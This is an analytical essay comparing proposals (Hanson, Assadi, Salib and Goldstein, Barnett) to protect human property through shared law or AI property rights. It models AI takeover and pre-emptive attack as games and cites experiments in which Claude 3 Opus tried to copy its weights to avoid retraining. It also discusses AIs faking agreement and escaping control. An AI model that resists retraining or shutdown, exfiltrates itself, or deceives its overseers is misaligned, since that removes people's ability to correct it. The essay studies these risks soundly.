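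Data centres were the closest the elections came to a fight over property. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on them in ten states, and voters opposed the industry in 40 of them. The votes were presumably about land, electricity and what a company may build next to other people's homes. Gage describes left-wing and Trump-supporting populists as being on the same side. People can evidently fight over property without dividing by party, at least where data centres are concerned.

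### Whether silence would help

If safety researchers say nothing about ownership, the existing rules stay in place until other people change them. Ruth's claim to her shares would then depend on current law and whatever amendments the best-funded groups could get passed. One such group, Leading the Future, finished the elections with more than $20 million unspent and is already talking about 2028.

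But this only shows that somebody should talk about property. Supporters of restraint can leave that to economists, unions and political parties, while safety researchers report on risks and stay credible with both sides.

A technical plan may itself decide who has power, which is a problem for this division of labour. A LessWrong commenter found it odd that people could discuss ethics and taking over the world while expecting never to reach a political controversy. The commenter argued that an AI that successfully served humanity would probably reduce the income and status of every politician now in office. The commenter also mentioned coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Someone building it would have to decide how much weight to give each person's wishes, which is much like designing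 a voting system. Christiano, too, admitted that his plan would not be politically clean. Even the goal of "human control", which eight in ten Americans want, doesn't specify which humans would have control.

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the LessWrong user garrison (2026) argues that partisan backing does not hurt a cause that is already popular. For example, Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock surveillance cameras, many people on the right insulted him but agreed with him. On this view, safety advocates should welcome partisan allies and fund groups on both sides.

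These are a few chosen examples, and they all depend on the cause already being popular. Regulating AI companies is popular, but letting AIs own property or guaranteeing today's shareholders a share of tomorrow's wealth may not be, and the poll results above don't show whether either is. So garrison's argument is least reassuring about the proposals most central to the case for restraint.

The case for restraint offers little evidence that avoiding talk of property reduces polarisation. Yudkowsky offered none, since he was writing about how to teach rationality. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* cites climate change and Covid as cautionary tales in a single sentence, without examining how either became partisan. Both disputes involved rules that cost people money or restricted their freedom, such as fuel taxes and business closures, which fits the fear that law and property make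 an issue political. But both also began with warnings from scientists, and technical language did not keep them out of politics.

AI has followed a similar course. Most writers on its long-term risks said little about property, and the subject became political anyway, through China, data centres and Trump. If they had said more, the subject might have become political sooner, or the result might have been worse. To help settle this, researchers could describe the same safety law to randomly chosen Democrats and Republicans, sometimes as a protection of property rights and sometimes as a safety measure, and see which description divides them more.

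Some property questions are probably more political than others. People will disagree about who should own the wealth from AI, because the answer moves money from some of them to others. A law against AIs tampering with the ledger that records Ruth's shares should be much easier to agree on, since Republicans and Democrats both want their brokerage statements to be accurate.

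## The case for shared law over shared values

In a 2009 blog post called "Prefer Law to Values", the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans and robots should share a law that both could accept, and that if they did, it wouldn't matter much what the robots wanted. He thought that his undergraduates and a group of experts were both asking for the wrong thing. Most of the students wanted future robots to be weak, stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot himself, they said he should lose all his human privileges. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values.

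### From choosing a country to choosing robots

Hanson starts with the example of having to leave your country and choose another. You would want friends nearby, buyers for your skills, good things at low prices, and little fear of theft or violence. You probably wouldn't look for a country full of short, sickly people you could feel superior to, and you wouldn't choose by how people there answered a survey about their values.

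Hanson then asks whom you should let into your country. He says you should want capable people who obey the law, because you can trade with them. Their tastes matter a little, since you might resent newcomers who crowd your favourite hiking trail and welcome ones who like the same food as you, because local shops would then stock more of it. But he thinks peace and productivity usually matter far more. The exceptions are that large numbers of immigrants could vote to overturn the laws you depend on, and that very unhappy ones might revolt.

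If Ruth, the nurse with ten Anthropic shares, were choosing a country to retire in, she would no longer care whether anyone there wanted to hire a nurse. She would still care about prices, friends and whether people would leave her savings alone.

Hanson applies these cases to robots in two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, they are like immigrants, and we should want them to be as capable as possible, provided they settle disputes by law. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans are like retirees abroad, with little to offer except what they own. Hanson writes that humans could still have "a long and prosperous future" if the robots keep the peace with us by the same law they use among themselves.

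The argument depends mostly on robots and humans using the same courts. If robots had separate courts, they could close the human ones without disturbing their own business. If everyone uses the same courts, a robot that helps a court ignore Ruth's title to her shares weakens the court that protects its own title. As long as the robot needs that court, it has a reason to respect Ruth's title even if it doesn't like her.

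The comparison with retirement is less comforting in other ways. A retiree who chooses Portugal can leave if the Portuguese turn against her, and the Portuguese have a reason to treat her well because they expect to grow old themselves. The exception for voting is also bigger than it looks, since AIs could easily outnumber people. A reader commenting on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. They would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive who needed to breathe, but people born later would pay the market price. The AIs would be obeying the law throughout. Hanson did say that you might prefer robots who vote like most voters, but that is a preference about their values.

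### Contracts between generations

The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI would always have benign values, and that any AI it built would too. In his reply, Hanson proposed strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts instead.

For example, Ruth could pay now for an income in old age. She could also leave money to whoever keeps a free clinic open, for as long as they do so. Younger generations, human or not, would then have a reason to carry out her wishes even if they didn't share them. Hanson argued that if courts enforced such contracts simply, consistently and for everyone, our descendants would hesitate to break them, because the damage could spread to all the other contracts their society depended on.

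Hanson thought that even attempting Chalmers's proof would require strict control over every later generation, whereas contracts between generations have worked many times before. He accepted that contracts would not work in every scenario. But the comparison is slightly too favorable to contracts, because Chalmers offered his proof as an ideal to aim for, and a court that reliably enforces Ruth's bequest against beings far more capable than its judges is also an ideal.

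Hanson was harsher in a response to a book chapter on AI by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which a forum user later reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. He argued that their fears were a case of an old conflict between generations. As change speeds up, people live to see younger and more powerful generations whose values they dislike, and it matters little whether those generations are biological. He called people who would hold back progress until they could control their descendants' values "value totalitarians". He also doubted that trying to give AI good values would work, since either every team building AI would have to do it, or the first successful team would have to do it and then stop all the others. He still thought the approach deserved to be among the options.

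The user who reposted this replied that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child does not mean we should treat it like one. Somebody has to choose an AI's design, so choosing a friendly one is no more "brainwashing" than choosing an unfriendly one. Another commenter pointed out that human generations have disagreed about gods and enemies, but children have not typically had both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents. This is a serious problem for Hanson's analogy, because the contracts he cites as precedents worked between people who all needed food, feared death and had parents.

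### Whether obeying the law is itself a value

A reader of Hanson's 2009 post asked why engineers who could build robots to value obeying the law would stop there, when they could presumably make the robots non-violent too. Forum commenters later raised the same objection about property.

Hanson can reply that an AI could obey the law, whatever its goals, because the consequences of breaking it would be too severe. Engineers wouldn't have to make it respect the law. Ruth's supermarket likewise follows food safety rules because it would otherwise face fines and lose customers, probably not out of respect for them. But somebody or something would have to keep the consequences of breaking the law severe.

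If that cost disappears, the AI has to care about the law for its own sake, and law loses much of its advantage over other values. Yudkowsky made a similar point about kindness in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*. He agreed that an AI would need to care about humans only a tiny bit to spare them, but he thought getting it to care a tiny bit was basically the same problem as getting it to care completely. Similarly, someone has to write all of Windows 11 even if a computer runs it only a tiny fraction of the time. If he is right, a small but reliable concern for human property could be about as hard to instil as a large one.

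Rules may still be easier to check than values. A blogger who largely agreed with Hanson pointed out that you can't predict exactly what a mind smarter than yours will do, so it is harder to tell from its behaviour whether it has your values than whether it kept a simple rule. We can find out whether a company gave its workers toilet breaks, but we can hardly work out whether its policy was the best possible by some agreed set of values. The programmer of an AI might still do best by giving it human values, but everyone else would have to take the programmer's word for it, whereas they could check whether the AI followed rules.

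The blogger made an exception for a first AI so powerful that only its programmer had any say, in which case values would matter most. A clean record is also limited evidence that an AI will keep obeying the law, because an AI that planned to break the law as soon as it could get away with it would have the same record as an honest one until then.

### Yudkowsky's case against relying on law

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on Hanson's blog in late 2008 and debated it again in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a LessWrong guide to the dispute. Much of their debate was about how quickly AI would improve, and their disagreement about law depends partly on that.

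Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's future was full of "little black boxes" that behaved like humans, only cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to look inside them. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, so he thought it physically possible to run a brain a million times faster. Designers could also enlarge it or rewrite its software. More minds are no substitute for better ones. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. If one AI improved this much before anyone else caught up, it would have no equals it needed to share a law with.

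Yudkowsky also expected trouble if there were many AIs of similar ability. They might well want a law among themselves, but he thought they could easily agree to write the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans out of the system", and that all the AIs would benefit. This directly challenges Hanson's condition that one law should cover everybody. Yudkowsky also disagreed with what he described as Hanson's expectation that AIs would be unable to coordinate against the old legal system for fear of losing their own protection under it.

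He also argued that if people were genuinely selfish, the economy would collapse or need vastly more spending on policing. Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate. He wrote that their simplest models are so stark that economists usually can't tell whether the agents in them are humans or AIs. He expected selfish agents to need somewhat more policing, but not vastly more.

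Hanson's reply is convincing about selfishness but less so about law. He says economists usually assume, among other things, that every deal is perfectly enforced, and that they drop an assumption when they have reason to. They have reason to drop this one, because the dispute is about who would enforce a deal against the most capable party. If no police force could, something else has to deter an AI from robbing humans.

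### Property as a convention among AIs

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI would have more to lose by violating property rights if it owned property itself. Assadi treats property as a convention, a rule that each party keeps because it expects the others to keep it.

Assadi uses Alaska as an example. Excluding federal property, Alaska's total wealth is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and those states would easily win a civil war. Part of the reason they don't is that other Americans care about Alaskans. But Assadi thinks the main reason is that people in Ohio, say, would wonder whether they were next. They would stop investing, and so would everyone they bought things from.

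He argues that AIs that owned property would be in much the same position as the people in Ohio, and would have a reason to leave human property alone. This doesn't require AIs to like humans, share their values or even trade with them. The argument also works when human labour is worthless and people live entirely off what they own, whereas Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights depends on AIs wanting to hire humans. Property rights might even restrain a "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that wants only more paperclips. It could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, which might get it more of them than revolting would, as long as it couldn't win a revolution by itself.

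Assadi denies that respect for property is a deep human instinct that AIs would lack. Hunter-gatherer bands typically expect a good hunter to share his kill, and they ridicule, ostracise and sometimes murder those who don't. If large societies respect property because it helps them coordinate, AIs could respect it for the same reason.

On AXRP, Assadi said that AIs should have the right to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own property such as land and shares. He would give these rights only to AIs with fairly consistent goals, which he thought ruled out the models available in early 2026. People could no longer own such AIs, but they could own the companies that make them, so Ruth would keep her shares.

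### An illustration with numbers

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to join other AIs in expropriating humans. If it joins, it gains G, its share of what they take minus the cost of taking it. But joining also creates a probability p that the precedent spreads and the AI loses L, the value of its own property and business. Leaving other motives aside, it abstains when its expected loss, pL, is greater than G.

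As an invented example, let G be $4 million and L be $80 million. If p is 20%, the expected loss is $16 million, which exceeds the gain, so the AI leaves humans alone. It would do so for any p above 5%.

Now suppose the AIs adopt a rule that nothing with a biological body can own property, and every AI is confident that the rule will never be extended to AIs. If p falls to 2%, the expected loss is only $1.6 million, so the AI joins, even though its feelings about humans and the amount it stands to gain or lose haven't changed.

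| Situation | G | L | p | pL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The precedent could easily spread | $4m | $80m | 20% | $16m | Abstain |
| AIs can single humans out safely | $4m | $80m | 2% | $1.6m | Join |
| The AI owns very little | $4m | $3m | 100% | $3m | Join |
| The AI owns nothing | $4m | $0 | any | $0 | Join |

An AI with nothing to lose has no such reason to hold back, which is why Assadi wants AIs to own property. But an AI that owns only a little will join in seizing human property even if it is certain to lose everything it has. The convention is therefore weakest early on, when humans own nearly everything, although AIs may then be too weak to succeed. The convention grows stronger as AIs get richer, provided that the human property they could seize doesn't grow as fast.

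However, p counts only the risk that the AI adds by joining. If a thousand other AIs are going ahead, they will set the precedent whether or not this one takes part, so abstaining just costs it $4 million. Every one of them might join in, even while wishing that the expropriation had never begun.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a related worry with Assadi that each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of starting an expropriation, but once one starts, the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 63%. Assadi found the possibility "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

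### Whether the AIs' law would include humans

Much of Filan's questioning was, in effect, about the size of p. Ohioans can easily imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place. But he asked why AIs wouldn't cut out whoever is useless if humans produce nothing and AIs do all the useful work. The useful AIs would have no obvious reason to feel threatened.

Assadi replied that useful AIs will not stay useful. In his example, the least capable AIs have work today, but newer models will eventually make them obsolete, and they will then live off their savings, as the humans already do. If these AIs help establish that the useless may lose their property, they put their own savings at risk. In a forum argument about AI and property, someone asked why today's legal systems don't dispossess pensioners. Others replied that workers expect to grow old, and that pensioners often have working relatives who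 care about them. An AI might share the first reason, but it is less clear that it would have the second.

Filan then supposed that the best AIs made up 60% of the workforce and would never become obsolete. Assadi thought they would still fear a strike by the other 40%, whose own property would look less safe. The best AIs would then face a small risk to their own holdings but a large loss of business. Filan objected that they could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option that conquerors of Alaska would not have. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers, which are easier to destroy than land. Neither knew whether this would still be true once people or AIs had good reason to protect the computers.

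Humans already have a chance to follow Assadi's reasoning, and mostly don't. We kill pigs even though a stronger species might one day treat us the same way. Assadi said that pigs cannot make or keep a bargain, and that most people have never thought about AIs judging them by how they treat pigs, whereas AIs will certainly expect successors. Filan replied that the argument had never depended on the weakest party keeping a bargain, because that party is protected by the others' fear of whoever is stronger than them. He was also fairly sure that most people who work on AI risk, and who therefore do think about successors, are not vegetarians, and Assadi conceded that he should perhaps become one again.

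AIs might also cooperate in ways that humans can't understand. Assadi compared this to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream, and Assadi thinks this holds when both parties began in the same system of property. However, the comparison leaves out that Amazon would face the police and a court if it robbed him, while the argument is supposed to work when no court could stop the AIs.

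Yudkowsky called the agreement to exclude humans trivial, but Assadi gives reasons to doubt that. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree because they hide information from each other or can't commit to keeping a promise. AIs might build a "treaty bot", a jointly designed AI that enforces their agreement, but one side could hide a flaw in it. Assadi also questions whether alliances would divide AIs from humans, since each alliance could include both. He adds that denying AIs any rights would make that division more likely.

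These are good reasons to think that AIs would find it hard to act as one, but excluding humans may not take that much coordination. Under the old English and American rule of coverture, a married woman generally couldn't own property in her own name, and men went on trading with each other for centuries without much fear of losing their own property rights. *Superintelligence and Law*, an article forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with humans and with each other. That would give AIs a stake in the courts, but the courts could still stop hearing Ruth's cases.

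### Wages as a reason to solve alignment

Assadi also argues that if the law entitled AIs to wages, AI companies would have to solve alignment to make money. A company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to hand over some of its wages, and Assadi thinks that only an aligned AI would do so.

Filan wondered why the danger of an AI rebellion wouldn't give companies an even stronger reason to improve alignment. Assadi replied that the danger falls on everyone, so each company bears only part of the harm its recklessness causes. He recalled that in Virginia's debate over abolition after Nat Turner's slave rebellion, someone compared slaveholding to running a tiger farm, which may profit the farmer but endangers the neighbours. With wages, by contrast, a company that improved its AI's alignment a little would collect a little more money.

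Filan had asked Salib whether his plan to give AIs rights was secretly a plan to pause AI, since companies might stop building AIs that could keep their earnings. Assadi took up the question and said his own plan was a pause that takes effect only if alignment turns out to be hard. As a compromise, the law could give the company a stake of less than 100% in the AI's earnings. Filan found this easier to believe, but a guaranteed share would weaken the company's incentive to align the AI, because the company would get paid whether or not the AI was aligned.

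Filan said that if a company can train an AI to give away its wages, it can probably train it to do whatever else people want, and then property rights hardly matter for safety. Assadi agreed that property rights would be much less useful if alignment were certain to last. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align but their successors' values to drift, and he wants the property system in place before that happens. But companies' incentive would be to build AIs that hand over their wages, which is a narrower goal than alignment. An AI with quite different long-term goals might hand over its wages for years because that was the best way to avoid being retrained.

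When Filan asked how likely a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement would be if the world took his advice, Assadi guessed about 5% to 10%, and perhaps twice that if it didn't. Much of the remaining risk came from the chance, which he considers small, that one AI or a tightly coordinated group could quickly outgrow the rest of the economy and stop needing it. He agreed that property rights would do little to protect humans from such an AI.

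## The case for letting AIs own property and make contracts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property, but their argument rests on trade. They argue that if the law gives AIs private law rights, AIs will leave humans alone because they gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them. In Assadi's argument, AIs leave human property alone because they fear for their own, which holds even if human labour is worthless.

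The argument covers AI systems that might win a conflict with humanity but might also lose it, which the article calls "moderate-power". Humans can switch off a weaker system. A much more powerful one could defeat humanity with almost no loss or risk to itself, so it would have little reason to bargain. A moderate-power AI plans ahead and is at least partly misaligned, but it doesn't have to be conscious.

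### Why present law could lead to conflict

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. Suppose the company finds that the AI's goals overlap 40% with its own, and that a replacement's would overlap 80%. The company then has good reason, and the legal right, to retrain or delete the AI. If the AI resists, for example by copying itself onto a competitor's servers, the police and courts will side with the company. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the risk that the old AI retaliates. An AI that plans ahead can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack first.

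Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or changing its goals. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. When either side attacks, it aims to win permanently, because a limited attack invites a counterattack. For example, an AI that killed only the chief executive who tried to shut it down would still face the rest of humanity.

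| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The numbers stand for how much each side gets of what it wants. If they leave each other alone, each gets 3,000, for a total of 6,000. A one-sided attack destroys 1,000 of that, and the attacker takes the remaining 5,000. If both attack, the fighting destroys 4,000 and each side can expect half of what is left. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

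If the AIs expect humans to ignore them, attacking gets them 5,000 and ignoring gets them 3,000. If they expect humans to attack, attacking gets them 1,000 and ignoring gets them nothing. Attacking is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have preferred the 3,000 each they would get by ignoring each other.

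The result depends on a high payoff for one-sided attacks. If such an attack left the attacker with only 2,500, each side would prefer to ignore a peaceful opponent, and peace could last. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model of conflict without law and the hardest to escape. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so the game shows only how present law could lead to war.

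There is some evidence that AIs resist changes to their goals. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. In one setup, the model tried to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's control between 35% and 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. However, the researchers had given it an opportunity to escape, and trying to escape is much less extreme than attacking humanity.

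### Why threats and protections fall short

Criminal law deters people by threatening to make them worse off. This doesn't work on an AI that expects its owner to delete it however it behaves, because a court has nothing worse to threaten. The threat could deter the AI only if good behaviour could save it, so humans have to offer it something first.

Humans could start by giving AIs a right against harm, such as protection from deletion or from forced changes to their goals. An AI's owner could still make it work all day on the owner's projects. Salib and Goldstein suppose that this right shifts 1,500 of the payoff from humans to AIs when AIs submit, leaving AIs with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying over going to war, which would get them 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting AIs over leaving them alone, which would get humans 3,000. This outcome is peaceful but strange,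 because if humans stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs could attack and get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

The peace is also fragile. If P is the prize for a one-sided attack and t is the amount the right transfers to AIs, then AIs obey only if t is more than 1,000, and humans are content only if P − t is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if P is more than 4,000. If P is 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no value of t can solve it.

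AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise. Humans lose whatever AIs gain from such a right, so humans will be tempted to repeal it. If AIs are getting stronger every year, humans may also want to attack while they can still win. An AI that expects this has the same reason to attack as before.

### How repeated contracts change the payoffs

An ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma too. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and seller get 3 each if both keep the bargain. If the seller delivers and the buyer refuses to pay, the buyer gets 5 and the seller gets nothing. If the buyer pays and the seller keeps the goods, the payoffs are reversed. Both therefore plan to cheat, so no sale takes place and each gets 1.

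A court changes this because if one side cheats, the other can sue for what it is owed. After legal costs, both end up with 2. Both would get 3 by keeping the bargain, so neither wants to cheat, and they seldom need the court.

Humans and AIs can make small contracts that a court could enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. If the humans then refused to hand over the computing time, a judge could order them to. But humans and AIs can't remove the risk of destroying each other by signing a contract not to, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to bring a case.

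In the full model, both sides choose in every round whether to trade or attack. An attack ends the game and gives the attacker 5,000 if the other side was trading. A round of trade gives each side only 3, but they can trade again. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has 5,001, which is more than an attacker gets. If each round lasted a day, that would take about four and a half years.

This treats a gain years from now as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that trade needs more rounds to overtake attack, which is true if the discount is small. If each round is worth 0.05% less than the one before, trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds. But at 0.1%, the total from trade can never exceed 3,000, so attacking is always better. Trade can overtake attack only if the discount is below 0.06% a round. With daily rounds, a 0.06%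 discount is equivalent to a chance of about 20% a year that trade will end for some outside reason. An AI that expected human workers to become useless within a few years might well discount future trade by more than that, which would make attacking the better choice.

The model also keeps the attacker's total at 5,000 however long the two sides have been trading. In a three-round version in the article's appendix, each round of trade yields 4 and a one-sided attack yields 10, so three rounds of trade yield 12 and beat attacking. But an AI that attacked in the third round would presumably keep the 8 it had already earned, and the humans would by then have more worth taking. So while trade makes peace more valuable, it may also make attacking more tempting.

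Even without these problems, mutual attack is a stable outcome, as is trade. If an AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Each side prefers peace only if it expects the other to prefer peace too. Salib and Goldstein therefore see legal rights partly as a way for humans to signal to AIs in advance that they intend to trade.

### Why contracts need property and tort law

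An AI gains nothing from a contract if someone else can take its payment. Salib pointed out on AXRP that if OpenAI's chief executive emptied a digital wallet used by GPT-6, the law would by default treat the coins as his. AIs also need to be able to sue for wrongs, because an owner who is free to damage an AI can present threats as offers. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich Jewish merchants and seized their assets. Foreign merchants couldn't collect debts from people the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to trade with Portugal.

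Filan suggested that reputation might do the same job. Suing an airline costs more than most tickets, for example, but a passenger can complain publicly. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but said it works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. He said large economies also need courts, because people in them do business with strangers.

There is also some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite Saumitra Jha, who found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and these people then voted for peace more often than those who weren't given the chance. In a 1999 review, Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider counted about twice as many studies linking trade to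 peace as studies finding the opposite. But all of this evidence is about trade between humans, who can't copy themselves or outgrow their trading partners in a few years, as AIs might.

### Whether humans would have anything to sell

AIs may want to buy land, power stations and computers from humans, but humans can sell each of these only once. Trade can therefore keep the peace for long only if AIs also want human labour.

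The economic argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at every task can still gain from trade by doing the tasks for which it gives up the least. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500.

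They apply this to an AI that only wants to find prime numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI values an hour on one of its chips at $1,000. Repairing a server itself would take six minutes of chip time, worth $100, that it could have spent finding primes. A human technician would need two hours for the same repair, but could charge up to $100, or $50 an hour. The more the AI values its chip time, the more it would be willing to pay the technician, even if the AI is far better at repairs.

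Jan Kulveit, a critic of post-AGI economics, objects that this assumes the AI can't start another copy of itself. If it can, it can do a repair without taking time away from finding primes, and the repair costs only as much as running the copy. If an extra hour on a chip costs 50 cents, the repair costs the AI 5 cents, and the technician can earn at most 2.5 cents an hour. Trade is still possible, as the theory predicts, but nobody could live on that wage. Kulveit says comparative advantage is consistent with wages 10,000 times below the minimum wage. The wage could even be zero, because AIs working at machine speed would find humans too much trouble to deal with, just as employers today don't hire five-year-olds at any wage.

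Salib and Goldstein consider what happens if AIs can be copied. Each copy needs a chip and electricity, so they expect inputs like these to limit how much AIs can do. If chips are the limit, human workers may do well, because people don't need AI chips to live. If energy is the limit, humans use up what the AIs are short of, and the AIs would do best to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

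The disagreement is mostly about whether chips will stay scarce. In another forum discussion of the article, Salib wrote that much depends on which resource runs short. He conceded that humans may be doomed if covering the Earth in solar panels is the cheapest way to relieve the shortage. A commenter answered that computing will keep getting more efficient, so scarcity is a poor basis for long-term hopes.

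Kulveit probably has the stronger argument. Factories make chips, and an AI that values chips at $1,000 an hour has a strong reason to build more factories. Salib and Goldstein note that there are infinitely many primes, so the AI will never run out of uses for its chips. But an AI that always wants more chips will also always want more energy, materials and land, and humans need land and energy too.

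Low wages would also weaken an AI's reason to keep the peace. The technician who earns 5 cents saves the AI at most 5 cents. If trade with humans were worth a thousandth as much to an AI as the model assumes, it would take about 1.67 million rounds of trade for the AI to gain more than it would by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once humans have nothing useful to offer. They hope to delay this by teaching people skills that complement AI, and perhaps by forbidding AIs to improve at some of the jobs humans still do better. If they are wrong about labour, Ruth can't rely on AIs wanting a nurse, and she would have to live on her ten shares.

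### Barnett's case for AI freedom

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, makes a similar case with less mathematics. He expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear before any AI is strong enough to seize power. Since their owners could alter them or shut them down at any time, some would try to escape and others would ask for their freedom. If humans responded only with tighter control, AIs would learn to hide their goals better, and humans would have to watch them more closely. Barnett would let such AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that they could pursue their goals in the open. He would keep some controls and would not grant every right an AI asked for.

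Barnett thinks humans would lose little by letting AIs own property and make contracts if alignment turns out to be easy, because an aligned AI could give its income to the people it is aligned with. He also argues on moral grounds that if satisfying preferences is what matters, as preference utilitarians believe, it is arbitrary to put human preferences above those of an equally sophisticated AI. But he rests his case mainly on the benefits to humans.

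A critic compared letting AIs own property and make contracts to ending burglary by giving burglars the money. Wherever the legal limits are set, some AI will gain by secretly breaking them. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it owns property, and perhaps more still if it also secretly starts a pandemic. The critic imagined an AI whose human business partners manage their side of a contract badly. If their deaths would double its expected wealth, the AI might kill them despite a 40% chance of getting caught.

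Barnett answered that people with very different preferences mostly live together peacefully because their institutions make crime not worth the risk. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not just because they want different things. The critic replied that people also have a strong desire to fit in, which AIs may lack, and that bargaining can't prevent a crime that benefits the criminal only if it stays secret.

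The critic is right that property rights don't remove an AI's incentive to cheat. But an AI that owns nothing has the same incentive and less for a court to take away. Barnett's proposal could therefore still be an improvement, unless owning property makes secret crimes much easier to commit. It might, because an AI with money can buy a laboratory, for example.

Sekatskaya has since made a more philosophical version of this case. She argues that developers in effect tell an AI to adopt their values or be destroyed, which gives any AI that values its own survival a reason to fake agreement. She thinks humans can't indefinitely keep control over faster and more intelligent systems, so she proposes a "synthetic social contract" that both sides would have reasons to accept. But if humans lose control, they will also find it harder to make an AI keep its side of the contract.

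### Who would end up with the wealth

Another commenter asked why humans wouldn't pass a law to confiscate AIs' wealth. Salib and Goldstein answer that this would end a trade that makes humans richer. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship have little or no vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. This is a good answer if humans act as a single player. But a government short of money might confiscate the wealth anyway, because it would get the money this year, while the losses from ending trade would fall on other people later.

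Salib accepted in the forum discussion that AIs could end up owning almost all property, but he compared humans to South Koreans trading with the United States. Americans are richer per person, but South Koreans are still far richer than they used to be.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that the economy would grow faster if AI workers were free than if they were property. Its evidence comes from human workers. For example, Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by between 39% and 86%. Even if AIs with rights consumed half of everything, humans would have more once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without those rights. If rights raised growth from 5% to 7% a year, that would take about 37 years. The comparison with serfs assumes that AIs work less hard when they can't keep what they earn,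 which may not be true of an AI whose training has made it want to do its job.

Salib and Goldstein would address inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs own them. But this makes the promise of property rights to AIs less clear, since an AI would have to trust humans not to let a heavy tax become confiscation. A small share of a huge economy could make someone very comfortable but give them little influence over the tax rate.

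### Whether rights would strengthen a hostile AI

An AI with money could buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make little difference for very weak or very powerful AIs. A weak AI stays under human control even if it has a bank account, and against an overwhelmingly powerful one, they write, "We are dead either way." For AIs in between, they think conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. The delay would do harm if the AI used its wealth to become so strong that it no longer feared a war or needed human workers.

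To keep AIs from becoming ungovernable, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to their property and contract rights. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and require them to report how they use their computing power. Courts would base fines on how much closer a violation brought an AI to being ungovernable, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any general right to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction, but they make no strong prediction about voting rights.

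They would also increase the losses from war. If a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. An off switch that only sometimes works would help, as would a system for crippling the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

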